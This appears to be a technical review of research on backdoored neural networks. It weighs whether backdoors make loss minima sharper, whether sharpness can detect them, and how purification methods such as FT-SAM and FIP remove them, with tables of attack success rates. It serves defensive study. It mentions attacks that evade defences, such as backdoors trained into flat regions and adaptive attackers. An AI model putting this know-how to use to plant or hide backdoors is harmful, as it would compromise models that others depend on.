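The proof compares the gradient at the trained weights θ₁ with the gradient at slightly different weights θ₂. It assumes that a small group of weights carries the backdoor and that a small change to this group, which gives θ₂, makes the network ignore the trigger. At θ₁, the network classifies a triggered image as the target class, so the loss against the correct label has a large gradient. At θ₂, the network recognizes the object and the gradient is small. The gradient for triggered images therefore changes a lot over a short distance, while the gradient for clean images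 changes little because the network recognizes them at both points.

The theorem relies mostly on the assumption about fragile weights, which is roughly that the backdoor is sensitive to small changes in the weights. That is close to what the theorem is meant to establish. L_c < L_b also doesn't follow from one pair of weights, because a Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair in the region, and the gradient for clean images could change faster elsewhere in it.

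Even if L_c < L_b holds, it doesn't show that training reaches a sharper minimum, because a ceiling on curvature only limits how sharp that minimum can be. Suppose one loss has two minima, with curvatures 1 and 100, and another has a single minimum with curvature 10. The first loss has a ceiling of at least 100, but if training on it ends in the flatter minimum, the curvature there is only 1, compared with 10 at the minimum of the other loss.

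The constants depend only on the architecture, the images, the labels and the region of weight space, not on training. A clean network of the same architecture, tested on the same triggered images with the same labels, has the same L_b. The theorem therefore compares two datasets, not the two trained networks that the claim is about.

The ceiling is also looser than necessary. Averaging the loss over the poisoned set also averages the gradients, so (1 − p)L_c + pL_b is a valid ceiling. With L_c = 1, L_b = 100 and p = 10%, it is 10.9 instead of 100. Rescaling the layers of a rectifier network can make the curvature arbitrarily large, so finite constants exist only if the region excludes such weights.

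### Independent measurements

The closest check is *BackdoorBench* (2024), the paper on the public benchmark of that name. It uses the same architecture and dataset and a 10% poison rate, but computes the Hessian on 1,024 images and treats clean and poisoned images separately.

On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were relatively flat. The exception was WaNet, whose largest eigenvalue was 176.2. The benchmark paper calls this very sharp and suggests that a backdoor can affect how a network learns ordinary images. But 176.2 is about a third of the lowest value Karim and colleagues report for any backdoored network.

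On poisoned images, sharpness depended on the trigger. With LF, SIG and Trojan, which apply the same trigger to every image, the network was even flatter on poisoned images than on clean ones. With Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers differ from image to image, it could be very sharp. It was also very sharp with BadNets, although that attack uses the same patch on every image. One proposed explanation is that the patch strongly activates a particular path through the network.

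These results are evidence that the two-distributions explanation doesn't hold in general. In the LF, SIG and Trojan networks, the poisoned images add less curvature than the clean ones, so the need to fit them can't explain why the mixed loss is sharp. A backdoor with a simple, uniform trigger may be an easy extra rule to learn.

The measurements of Karim and colleagues contradict those in *BackdoorBench* if both used only clean images. For most attacks, the conflict would lessen if Karim and colleagues had included triggered images with their correct labels. The SIG results are harder to reconcile, because SIG's triggered training images already have correct labels, yet SIG-backdoored networks are sharp in one set of measurements and flat in the other. Differences in the training recipe or the small batch could be responsible. Testing this would require measuring the same saved networks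 in both ways.

*BackdoorBench* also measured networks after four defences against BadNets and Blended. The networks generally became sharper, especially under ABL, which unlearns suspicious examples during training, and ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes. Karim and colleagues report the reverse for ANP. *BackdoorBench* warns that curvature on poisoned images is not meaningful for a defended network, because the network is no longer at a minimum for those images. The same warning would apply to triggered images scored against their correct labels in a backdoored network.

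Simpler models point to small effects or to none. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), poisoning a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian only marginally. The Hessian with respect to the input pixels, which measures how the loss curves as the image changes, rose substantially more. In the two-class case, the formulas show why:

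weight Hessian = average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ

input Hessian = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

where x is the image, w the weights and p the predicted probability. A small trigger barely changes the images, so the first matrix stays much the same. But the model needs large weights on the trigger's pixels, and these enlarge the second. Logistic regression has no separate sharp and flat basins for training to choose between, so the experiment can't test that part of the claim. It does show that a model can learn a backdoor with little change in the curvature over its weights.

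*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looked at where a backdoor lies in weight space, using a convolutional network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The researchers trained the network on clean MNIST images, then added a backdoor triggered by a blended noise pattern. Over five random seeds, the network reached a clean accuracy of 93.5% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.6%.

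The researchers subtracted the network's weights before the backdoor was added from its weights afterward to get the change that implements the backdoor. They then split this change into components along the Hessian's eigenvectors and found that it lay mostly in flat directions. This resembles the two-weight example, where the backdoor lies along b, the direction in which the clean loss hardly curves. The result covers only one tiny network and one trigger, but it shows that a working backdoor need not lie in the directions where the loss curves most.

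### Sharpness as a way to detect backdoors

A reliable difference in sharpness between backdoored and clean models would be useful even if nobody could explain it. A defender could measure the loss on clean data around a downloaded model's weights and reject the model if the minimum was too sharp.

The first problem is choosing a threshold. Karim and colleagues' clean network had a largest eigenvalue of about 20, but the clean 20-layer ResNet that Yao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had one of about 150, close to the value for WaNet in *BackdoorBench*. A threshold of 300 would separate the clean and backdoored networks in the table above and correctly classify this ResNet as clean, but it would miss WaNet. A threshold on the trace can instead flag clean networks. The clean 32-layer network that Yao and colleagues trained without batch normalization had a trace of about 10,000, higher than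 any in the table, so any trace threshold that separates the networks there would flag it.

To show that sharpness is a signature of backdoors, researchers would therefore need to compare many clean and backdoored networks trained with the same range of recipes. The twin networks of Xu and colleagues are a suitable design, but the networks compared should have similar clean accuracy, so that a generally worse fit isn't mistaken for a backdoor. The test also needs control networks trained with wrong labels but no trigger. It should cover a range of poison rates, because a difference that appears only at 10% would be little help against an attacker who poisons 1% of the training data.

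The number of clean networks tested limits how well the false-alarm rate can be estimated. If a test raises no alarms on n clean networks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 clean networks, even if none of them triggers an alarm. A 5% rate may still be too high. Suppose 1% of 10,000 public models have backdoors, and the test catches 90% of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

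No detector with published error rates seems to rely on a high eigenvalue or trace alone. The closest example is from TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists Hessian analysis among the ways to find backdoors from a model's weights and credits it with solving challenges in detection competitions. The stated premise is that backdoors change the Hessian spectrum. This is weaker than claiming that they increase sharpness, since a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned models can use a change in either direction.

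In some detection methods, the backdoored model has the smoother loss landscape. *CLIBE* (2024) presents a detector for text-classifier backdoors triggered by an abstract property of the text, such as how unpredictable the wording is. The detector alters some of the model's weights until the model assigns a few sample texts to a suspected target label, then checks whether the model assigns other texts to that label too. After this alteration, ten backdoored models had smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten clean ones. These eigenvalues were not measured at the original minimum, so they don't directly contradict Karim and colleagues' findings.

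*Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a backdoor detector for models that link images and text. The detector searches for an internal feature that acts like a trigger and examines how the loss changes around it, with the weights held fixed. In backdoored models, the loss forms a smooth bowl around the feature because training placed the feature at a minimum. The search also finds somewhat trigger-like features in clean models, but the loss around them is irregular.

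Other researchers use sharpness only to describe a network's condition. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, records the largest eigenvalue along with the size of the weights and the effective rank of a layer, roughly the number of independent directions it uses.

A sharpness test would also miss some backdoors that attackers write directly into the weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that these backdoors mostly gave smaller Hessian eigenvalues than poisoned training did, by a factor of up to 77.

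## Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization

To test whether flattening removes backdoors, researchers fine-tune a backdoored network on clean data with an optimizer designed to find flat minima, then check whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls. This test doesn't require settling whether backdoored networks are unusually sharp. With sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the ASR usually falls, and by far more than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it is much less clear that flatness is the reason.

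### How SAM updates the weights

Ordinary training looks for weights w at which the loss L(w) is low. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed looking for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimize over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

The inner maximum is the highest loss within a distance ρ of w, which equals the loss at w plus the neighbourhood sharpness. Finding it exactly at every update would take too long, so SAM assumes that the loss rises fastest along the gradient and makes each update in two steps:

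1. Compute the gradient g at w and step up to w + ε, where ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w + ε, go back to w and step down using that second gradient.

For a small step ε, the second gradient is roughly g + Hε, where g is the ordinary gradient and H is the Hessian. The term SAM adds, Hε, is largest in directions where the loss curves most.

Each SAM update computes two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To compensate, Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many epochs, and SAM still did better. For one large network on CIFAR-10, it cut the test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. The update also omits a term of the true gradient that arises because ε depends on w. In an initial experiment, restoring that term made the results worse, so following the stated objective more closely does not necessarily improve training.

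### Large weights and the adaptive step

FT-SAM, the purification method of Zhu and colleagues, applies SAM to a small set of clean examples to find a flat region of the loss on those examples.

They developed the method after finding that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the neurons most involved in a backdoor. To identify these neurons, they measured how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an image. For all ten attacks they tried, the neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded most to the trigger tended to have large weight norms, meaning that the vector of their incoming weights was long. A defender can measure these norms without having the trigger.

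FT-SAM therefore uses the adaptive step of Kwon and colleagues, which moves large weights further:

ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖

Here T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large, the larger one moves four times as far. *SAMSON* (2022) describes the resulting neighbourhood as an ellipsoid instead of a sphere, extending further in the directions of large weights.

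The radius limits absolute changes to the weights in ordinary SAM and relative changes in FT-SAM. Foret and colleagues suggest a default of 0.05 for ordinary SAM, while Zhu and colleagues use 2 for FT-SAM on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, a radius of 2 would allow each weight to change by about 0.06%.

### The two-weight example again

Suppose fine-tuning has reached (0.1, 1) in the two-weight example, where b carries the backdoor. The gradient of the clean loss there is (0.1, 0.01). With a radius of 0.5, the two versions of SAM take uphill steps in very different directions.

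| Method | Step up along a | Step up along b | Clean gradient along a | Clean gradient along b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | none | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| Ordinary SAM | 0.498 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.0105 |
| Adaptive SAM | 0.035 | 0.354 | 0.135 | 0.0135 |

Ordinary SAM takes nearly all of its step along a, where the clean loss is steep, so the push on the backdoor weight, b, grows by only 5%. The adaptive version takes most of its step along b because b is the larger weight, and the push grows by 35%. This gain is still modest, since at a learning rate of 0.1, halving b would take about 460 steps instead of 690.

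The adaptive step removes this backdoor faster but doesn't find a flatter minimum, because a quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere. For the same reason, the example can't show whether SAM would move a real network from a sharp basin to a flat one, or whether doing so would remove a backdoor. The example also assumes that the larger weight encodes the backdoor. If a were 1 and b were 0.1, the adaptive step would leave the gradient along b almost unchanged.

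### Results on ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images. They used two convolutional networks, PreActResNet18 and VGG19-BN, and compared FT-SAM with ordinary fine-tuning and seven other defences. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, except in some clean-label attacks, and FT-SAM used a set of clean examples 5% the size of the training set.

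On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, FT-SAM cut the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 38.81%. No attack's ASR stayed above 5%. The average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, but the gain came from two clean-label attacks, whose networks started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points each. Across the other eight attacks, clean accuracy fell by about half a point on average.

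Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, from 56.35% to 52.18%, while the average ASR fell from 89.64% to 1.16%. On GTSRB, Zhu and colleagues report that ASR fell from 97.71% to 0.57% and accuracy fell by only a third of a percentage point.

FT-SAM also needs little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, the highest remaining ASR was 4.64%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data left the Trojan backdoor with an ASR of 99.70%. FT-SAM again reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 93.47% to 90.63% for the Trojan network.

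When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training data, Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 75.59% to 3.21%. However, their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning at that poison rate is unreliable because its figures are identical to those for a 5% poison rate on all ten attacks, which looks like a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues show that using FT-SAM instead of ordinary fine-tuning after pruning, which deletes suspicious neurons, usually lowers the ASR. But when they first pruned the neurons that were inactive on clean images, FT-SAM left one clean-label backdoor with an ASR of 33.76% and the LF backdoor with an ASR of 17.42%. Without pruning, FT-SAM had brought both below 4%.

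### What the ablations change

Zhu and colleagues varied the radius from 1 to 8 for four attacks. A small radius could leave part of the backdoor in place, most noticeably for Blended and LF, but the results changed little over a wide range of larger values. This stability helps because a defender can't choose the radius by watching the ASR. Zhu and colleagues still used different radii for different set-ups. With PreActResNet18, they used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and with VGG19-BN they used 6 for all three datasets.

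Zhu and colleagues ran two further ablations relevant to why FT-SAM works. In one, they replaced the adaptive step with ordinary SAM at a radius of 0.5. In the other, they dropped SAM and fine-tuned with a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but doesn't target flatness. The table shows the ASR for the six attacks on which they tried all four methods, with γ set to 0.01.

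| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight penalty | Ordinary SAM | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.70% | 0.80% | 1.53% | 1.63% |
| Blended | 82.22% | 1.24% | 2.44% | 4.91% |
| Input-aware | 65.85% | 11.06% | 1.39% | 1.07% |
| LF | 93.89% | 13.59% | 6.73% | 3.81% |
| SSBA | 90.04% | 2.58% | 5.78% | 2.80% |
| Trojan | 35.50% | 9.98% | 14.02% | 4.12% |
| Average ASR | 61.5% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
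| Average clean accuracy | 92.2% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

Ordinary SAM provides most of the defense without the adaptive step, which mainly helps against Trojan and with clean accuracy. The gap between ordinary and adaptive SAM is smaller in a real network than in the two-weight example, where ordinary SAM hardly changes the backdoor weight. Zhu and colleagues found that even ordinary SAM moves large-norm neurons further than small-norm ones, and that the adaptive step only strengthens this tendency.

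The weight penalty also comes close, although it reduces accuracy more and its strength is hard to set. At half the strength it left LF at 33.13%, and at five times the strength clean accuracy fell to between 28% and 49%.

### Smaller weights or a flatter minimum?

Zhu and colleagues explain FT-SAM mainly by its effect on weight norms. Their plots for the last convolutional layer, where most norms lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, show almost no change after ordinary fine-tuning. After FT-SAM, the norms are lower overall, and they fall most for the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger. The norms are also closer together, which Zhu and colleagues take to mean that a few neurons can no longer dominate the network's decisions. The paper plots the norms but doesn't tabulate them, so the average fall is hard to state precisely.

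The FT-SAM paper's explanation of how the neurons' weight norms shrink starts with the gradients. At the first update, the gradients were much larger in FT-SAM than in ordinary fine-tuning, and largest for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. But a large gradient only means that a neuron's weights will change a lot. The weights could grow or change direction instead of shrinking, so the gradients alone don't explain the lower norms.

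Zhu and colleagues also say in their introduction that the network benefits from escaping its current local minimum. This is close to Karim and colleagues' explanation. But Zhu and colleagues didn't measure curvature before or after purification, so their experiments can't show that FT-SAM left a sharp minimum or reached a flat one.

The weight penalty results somewhat support the norm explanation, since the penalty does not target flatness and still removed most of the backdoors. The Input-aware attack is a counterexample. Its ASR stayed at about 11% as γ rose from 0.001 to 0.01, whereas both versions of SAM brought it close to 1%. Shrinking all the weights harder evidently does not reproduce everything SAM does, although shrinking the right neurons still might.

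The two explanations are also hard to separate. Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a bound on test loss that contains both the highest loss in the neighbourhood and the norm of the weights. Shrinking a weight can by itself lower adaptive sharpness, the measure that FT-SAM approximately minimizes. In the two-weight example with a at zero and a radius of 0.5, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 cuts the adaptive sharpness of the clean loss from 0.00625 to 0.00156, while the Hessian stays the same.

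The rescaling objection to the Hessian also applies to weight norms, so lowering the norm of one layer can't remove a backdoor unless the function the network computes also changes.

As a first test, researchers could compute the Hessian and the adaptive sharpness of the clean loss, the gradient, and the norms in every layer for each of the four kinds of fine-tuned network in the table. If the weight penalty lowered the ASR while leaving the clean loss as sharp as before, flattening would not be necessary for lowering the ASR, though it might still be sufficient.

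Direct interventions would give better evidence about causes. One is to run SAM but rescale each neuron's weights to their original norm after every update, so that only their direction can change. If the ASR still fell, lower norms could not be the reason. The reverse experiment is to skip fine-tuning and scale down the backdoor-related neurons by the amounts FT-SAM shrank them. In a control network, an equal number of other neurons would be scaled down. If only the first network lost its backdoor, shrinking those particular neurons would be enough to remove it. Both experiments require knowing the trigger, which is no obstacle in a laboratory.

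### FT-SAM in other researchers' tests

Karim and colleagues compared FT-SAM with their own method, which penalizes curvature through the Fisher information. They also applied FT-SAM to networks without a backdoor. The figures are in percentage points. Each is an average over the attacks on that dataset, except in the last column, which shows a single clean network.

| Dataset | Fall in ASR | Fall in clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Fall in accuracy, clean network |
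|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.29 | 4.53 | 1.41 |
| GTSRB | 96.07 | 3.58 | 2.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.91 | 5.85 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet | 94.80 | 4.24 | 5.43 |

These results confirm that FT-SAM greatly lowers the ASR, even on ImageNet, but they show a much larger loss of accuracy than Zhu and colleagues reported. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 92.96% to 86.17%, whereas in the original experiments it rose slightly. A smaller clean dataset could explain part of the gap, since the original BadNets network also lost nearly three points with 1% of the training data. The last column matters to defenders who don't know whether their model has a backdoor, because on ImageNet they could lose more than five points of accuracy by applying FT-SAM to a network without one.

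FT-SAM was weaker against two CIFAR-10 attacks that manipulate the network's deeper features, leaving attack success rates (ASRs) of 18.81% and 10.36%. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning nearly disappeared on three datasets of photographs in which the network has to label several objects at once. Ordinary fine-tuning left ASRs of 17.2% to 19.3% on these datasets, and FT-SAM left 14.3% to 17.9%. On two datasets of human actions in video, FT-SAM left ASRs of 14.7% and 10.4%.

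Average clean accuracy may also understate the damage. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair. In one CIFAR-100 network, pruning lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points but lowered one class's accuracy by 52 points. The paper did not test FT-SAM, but an average can hide such losses whatever the repair method. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an overall loss of 4.53 points could mean that every class lost 4.53 points, or that one lost about 45 and the rest lost nothing. One class could lose even more if others gained. Ordinary fine-tuning did fairly well by this measure on a CIFAR-10 BadNets network, where the worst-affected class lost 2.60 points.

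### How researchers test such defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Only about 5% reported the defence's running time, and most did not discuss its effect on a clean model.

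By these standards, the original evaluation of FT-SAM covers a broader range of attacks than most, but it has some of the same gaps. It includes neither ImageNet nor a transformer, and its tables give one figure per attack with no spread over repeated runs. Karim and colleagues tested FT-SAM on ImageNet and measured its effect on clean networks. Neither evaluation establishes how well FT-SAM works against an adaptive attacker, and it fails against some backdoors that attackers trained to lie in flat regions. Even when ASR is low right after purification, the backdoor can still return with further training.

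Abad and colleagues also reran 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. They did not test FT-SAM, but they did test two methods that Zhu and colleagues had compared it with. NAD fine-tunes the network to imitate a cleaner copy of itself, and I-BAU trains it to resist trigger-like changes to the input. Both badly damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the defences that ran on ImageNet either left a high ASR or made the network nearly useless on ordinary images.

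Those reruns used each method's default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. FT-SAM would also be hard to judge on default settings, since its developers quadrupled the radius when they moved from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. Results also vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times per defence, clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Differences of two or three points in ASR between single runs, such as the one between ordinary SAM and FT-SAM on LF, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

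## Fine-tuning with a Fisher-information penalty on curvature

SAM finds flat regions indirectly, by testing how far the loss rises nearby. Karim and colleagues instead penalize an estimate of the clean loss's curvature while fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean images, a method they call Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP). They also measured curvature after purification and ran FIP without the penalty. These experiments come closer than the FT-SAM experiments to testing whether flattening removes the backdoor.

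### Three terms in one objective

FIP minimizes

clean loss + η_F × Tr(F) + (η_r/2) × Σᵢ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

The clean loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the defender's images. With this term alone, FIP would be plain fine-tuning.

The penalty uses Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher information matrix, as a proxy for curvature. F is computed from the gradient, for each image, of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the network's weights. It is the average outer product of these gradients, so its trace is their average squared length. The trace is low when small changes to the weights barely affect the log-probabilities of the correct labels.

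The last term, which Karim and colleagues call the clean accuracy retainer, penalizes each weight wᵢ for moving away from its value w̄ᵢ in the backdoored network. The penalty is heavier for weights that matter more to clean images. F̄ᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, measures this importance and is computed once on clean images before purification starts. The term is meant to preserve the network's accuracy on clean images without preserving the backdoor.

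On CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues fine-tune for 50 epochs on 500 clean images, with η_F = 0.001 and η_r = 5. To save time, they backpropagate through Tr(F) only every tenth step.

If the Fisher matrix in the two-weight example equals the clean Hessian, it has curvature 1 along a and 0.01 along the backdoor weight b. The retainer then penalizes a change in b 100 times less than the same change in a, as intended. But the curvature penalty has no effect, because a quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere. The clean loss pulls b towards 0 with a gradient of 0.01b, the retainer pulls it back towards 1 with a gradient of 0.05(1 − b), and b settles at 0.83. Plain fine-tuning would eventually take b to 0. The curvature penalty can help only if the clean loss is flatter at weights without the backdoor than at the backdoored ones.

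### From the largest eigenvalue to the Fisher trace

Karim and colleagues start from a penalty on the spectral norm of the Hessian H, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Computing it at every step would be too slow, so a lemma replaces it with something cheaper:

spectral norm of H ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F)

The inequality holds whenever no eigenvalue is negative, because a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any one of them. The proof relies on this condition without stating it. The inequality can fail when some eigenvalues are negative. For example, eigenvalues of 10, −4 and −5 give a trace of 1 and a spectral norm of 10. The Hessian of the clean loss has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum of that loss, but a backdoored network starts fine-tuning at a minimum of the mixed loss and then passes through points that need not be minima of either loss.

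Even where the inequality holds, the bound is loose. The BadNets network's trace was more than eleven times its largest eigenvalue, so an optimizer could greatly reduce the trace by flattening many mildly curved directions without changing the steepest one.

The approximation Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F) also depends on which label is used to calculate F. The first part of an image's contribution to the Hessian, JᵀAJ, is exactly its Fisher information if the label is drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The paper's definition uses the true label instead. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the image counts towards JᵀAJ with a factor of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but towards F with a factor of 0.1² = 0.01. At 99%, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

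The two versions agree on average if the network is wrong as often as its probabilities imply. The network is usually wrong less often than that on images it has just fitted, so Tr(F) understates the curvature. The network can also lower Tr(F) by becoming more confident about the 500 clean images, without changing any of its predictions.

### Tuning only the singular values

Most of the published results come from a faster variant, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and splits the matrix into a sum of patterns. Each pattern maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, with a strength called its singular value. The variant freezes the directions and tunes only the strengths. It doesn't let a strength fall below zero, so fine-tuning can switch a pattern off but can't reverse it.

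In the example Karim and colleagues give, a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 × 5 filters has 819,200 weights, but only 256 singular values when rearranged as a 256 × 3,200 matrix. On CIFAR-10, they report an average purification time of 20.8 seconds, compared with 98.1 seconds for FT-SAM. The 20.8 seconds exclude the initial decomposition, which takes another 3.63 seconds for ResNet-18.

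Karim and colleagues (2023) saved time differently, by fine-tuning only the last layer. They used natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. This shortens steps in directions where the loss curves steeply and lengthens them where it is flat.

In the two-weight example, dividing the clean gradient along b by its curvature of 0.01 makes the step 100 times longer. At a learning rate of 0.1, b then halves in about 7 steps instead of 690. The Hessian stays the same, so a natural gradient can remove a backdoor without flattening the loss landscape.

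### Results on fourteen attacks

Karim and colleagues tested FIP on CIFAR-10 against 14 attacks, most of them at a 10% poison rate. On average, ASR fell by 95.86 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.28. FT-SAM lowered ASR by nearly as much in the same experiments but reduced accuracy twice as much, so FIP's main advantage is that it preserves more accuracy. It also does so in networks that never had a backdoor. On ImageNet, FIP lowered the accuracy of such a network by 1.55 points, less than a third of the drop under FT-SAM.

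FIP also needs little data. With a single clean image per class, it cut the ASR of the BadNets network to 7.38% and kept clean accuracy at 83.82%, while FT-SAM reached an ASR of 10.46% and an accuracy of 74.10%. When the attacker had poisoned half of the training set, FIP still cut the BadNets ASR to 4.53%, and accuracy fell by less than three points. On a small vision transformer, FIP left ASR between 1.48% and 3.63% for four attacks, similar to its results on convolutional networks.

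FIP was less effective against some backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the composite attack, whose trigger is a mixture of ordinary image features, still had an ASR of 14.60% after FIP. One clean-label attack on a 3D point cloud classifier had an ASR of only 66.0% before FIP and 19.4% after it, slightly higher than after FT-SAM.

ASR also doesn't measure whether the network classifies triggered images correctly. Karim and colleagues measured the share of triggered images that the purified network put in their original class. For BadNets it was 86.82%, close to the network's accuracy on clean images. For SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, it was only 55.18%. The SIG trigger still caused many mistakes, although it sent fewer than 1% of images to the attacker's class. This may be partly because the pattern makes the images harder for any network to recognize.

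Karim and colleagues state that they have no theoretical guarantee that FIP removes a backdoor.

### Switching off the curvature penalty

If flattening removes the backdoor, FIP should work much worse without Tr(F). Karim and colleagues ran this ablation on eight of the attacks. The ASR and accuracy figures below are averages over those eight, and the running times are over all 14.

| Version of FIP | ASR | Clean accuracy | Seconds |
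|---|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 99.7% | 91.9% | – |
| Fast variant, both penalties | 1.5% | 89.6% | 20.8 |
| Fast variant, no curvature penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% | 14.4 |
| Fast variant, no retainer | 1.4% | 86.9% | 18.6 |
| All weights, both penalties | 1.8% | 89.1% | 91.7 |

About 97% of the fall in ASR happens without the curvature penalty. That version still includes clean fine-tuning of the singular values and the retainer. The retainer can hardly be what removes the backdoor, since it is designed to keep weights where they were and ASR is no higher without it.

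The penalty lowered ASR for all eight attacks, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The last few percentage points also matter, because a ten-class network that misclassifies 10% of images will put about 1% of all images in any given wrong class by accident. An ASR of 1.5% is therefore close to what one would expect from a network with no backdoor, whereas at 4.6% some of the backdoor probably remains.

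The ablation and the main comparison report slightly different ASRs for two attacks after full FIP: 1.04% and 2.04% for CLB, and 0.12% and 0.92% for SIG. Using the higher figures would raise the average with both penalties only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

A more serious gap is that Karim and colleagues don't report the curvature of the networks purified without the penalty. If those networks stayed sharp, a backdoor can lose most of its effect without any flattening. If they became flat, ordinary fine-tuning also flattens networks, and it would still be unclear whether the flattening weakened the backdoor.

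In tests by the same laboratory, plain fine-tuning of all the weights did nearly as well. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 6.0%, and 4.81% for Blended. Zhu and colleagues had found an ASR of 82.22% for Blended after plain fine-tuning, even though they used more clean data.

The fine-tuning settings probably explain much of this difference. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images at two learning rates. The Blended backdoor's ASR was 47.17% after fine-tuning at 0.01 and 10.20% at 0.02. Averaged over six attacks, the higher rate cut ASR from 12.4% to 3.0% but doubled the loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 points. How much a curvature penalty can improve on the baseline therefore depends on how aggressively the baseline fine-tunes the network,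 and the FIP ablation used an already strong baseline.

A penalty of this kind can matter far more when plain fine-tuning works poorly. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) fine-tunes speech-command classifiers with a penalty on the length of the gradient, which is closely related to Tr(F). Plain fine-tuning failed to lower the attack success rate, while adding the penalty lowered it substantially with a similar loss of clean accuracy. This shows that the penalty helps, but not that it helps by flattening the minimum, because it also changes the direction and size of every update.

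### Curvature after purification

For the BadNets network, FIP cut the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 573.8 to 2.79 and its trace from 6,625.8 to 16.94. The two papers by Karim and colleagues together report the largest eigenvalue for several treatments of this network.

| BadNets network | Largest eigenvalue | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 573.8 | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning, last layer only | 556.1 | 98.27% |
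| ANP | 8.42 | 6.87% |
| Plain fine-tuning, all layers | 4.42 | 4.87% |
| FIP | 2.79 | 1.86% |

ASR and curvature fall together, as the flattening claim predicts. But plain fine-tuning, which has no curvature penalty, still lowered the largest eigenvalue by more than 99% in Karim and colleagues' measurements. Evidently, ordinary fine-tuning can produce this level of flatness without the penalty.

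ANP, which prunes neurons, is a poor control, although it seems to support the same conclusion. Wu and Wang developed it after multiplying the weights and biases of individual neurons by factors close to 1, chosen to raise the clean loss as much as possible. At equal strength, these changes caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. The backdoored networks also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though none had a trigger. This is evidence for a kind of sharpness in the clean loss itself, measured over a finite distance and relative to the size of the weights.

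ANP gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 and adjusts the masks to minimise both the clean loss and the highest clean loss that small perturbations of the neurons can produce. It then deletes the neurons with the smallest masks. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to mask, so 500 clean images are enough. But the highest loss under perturbation is a form of neighbourhood sharpness, so minimising it also favours flatness. A flat network after ANP therefore doesn't show that removing the backdoor alone produces flatness.

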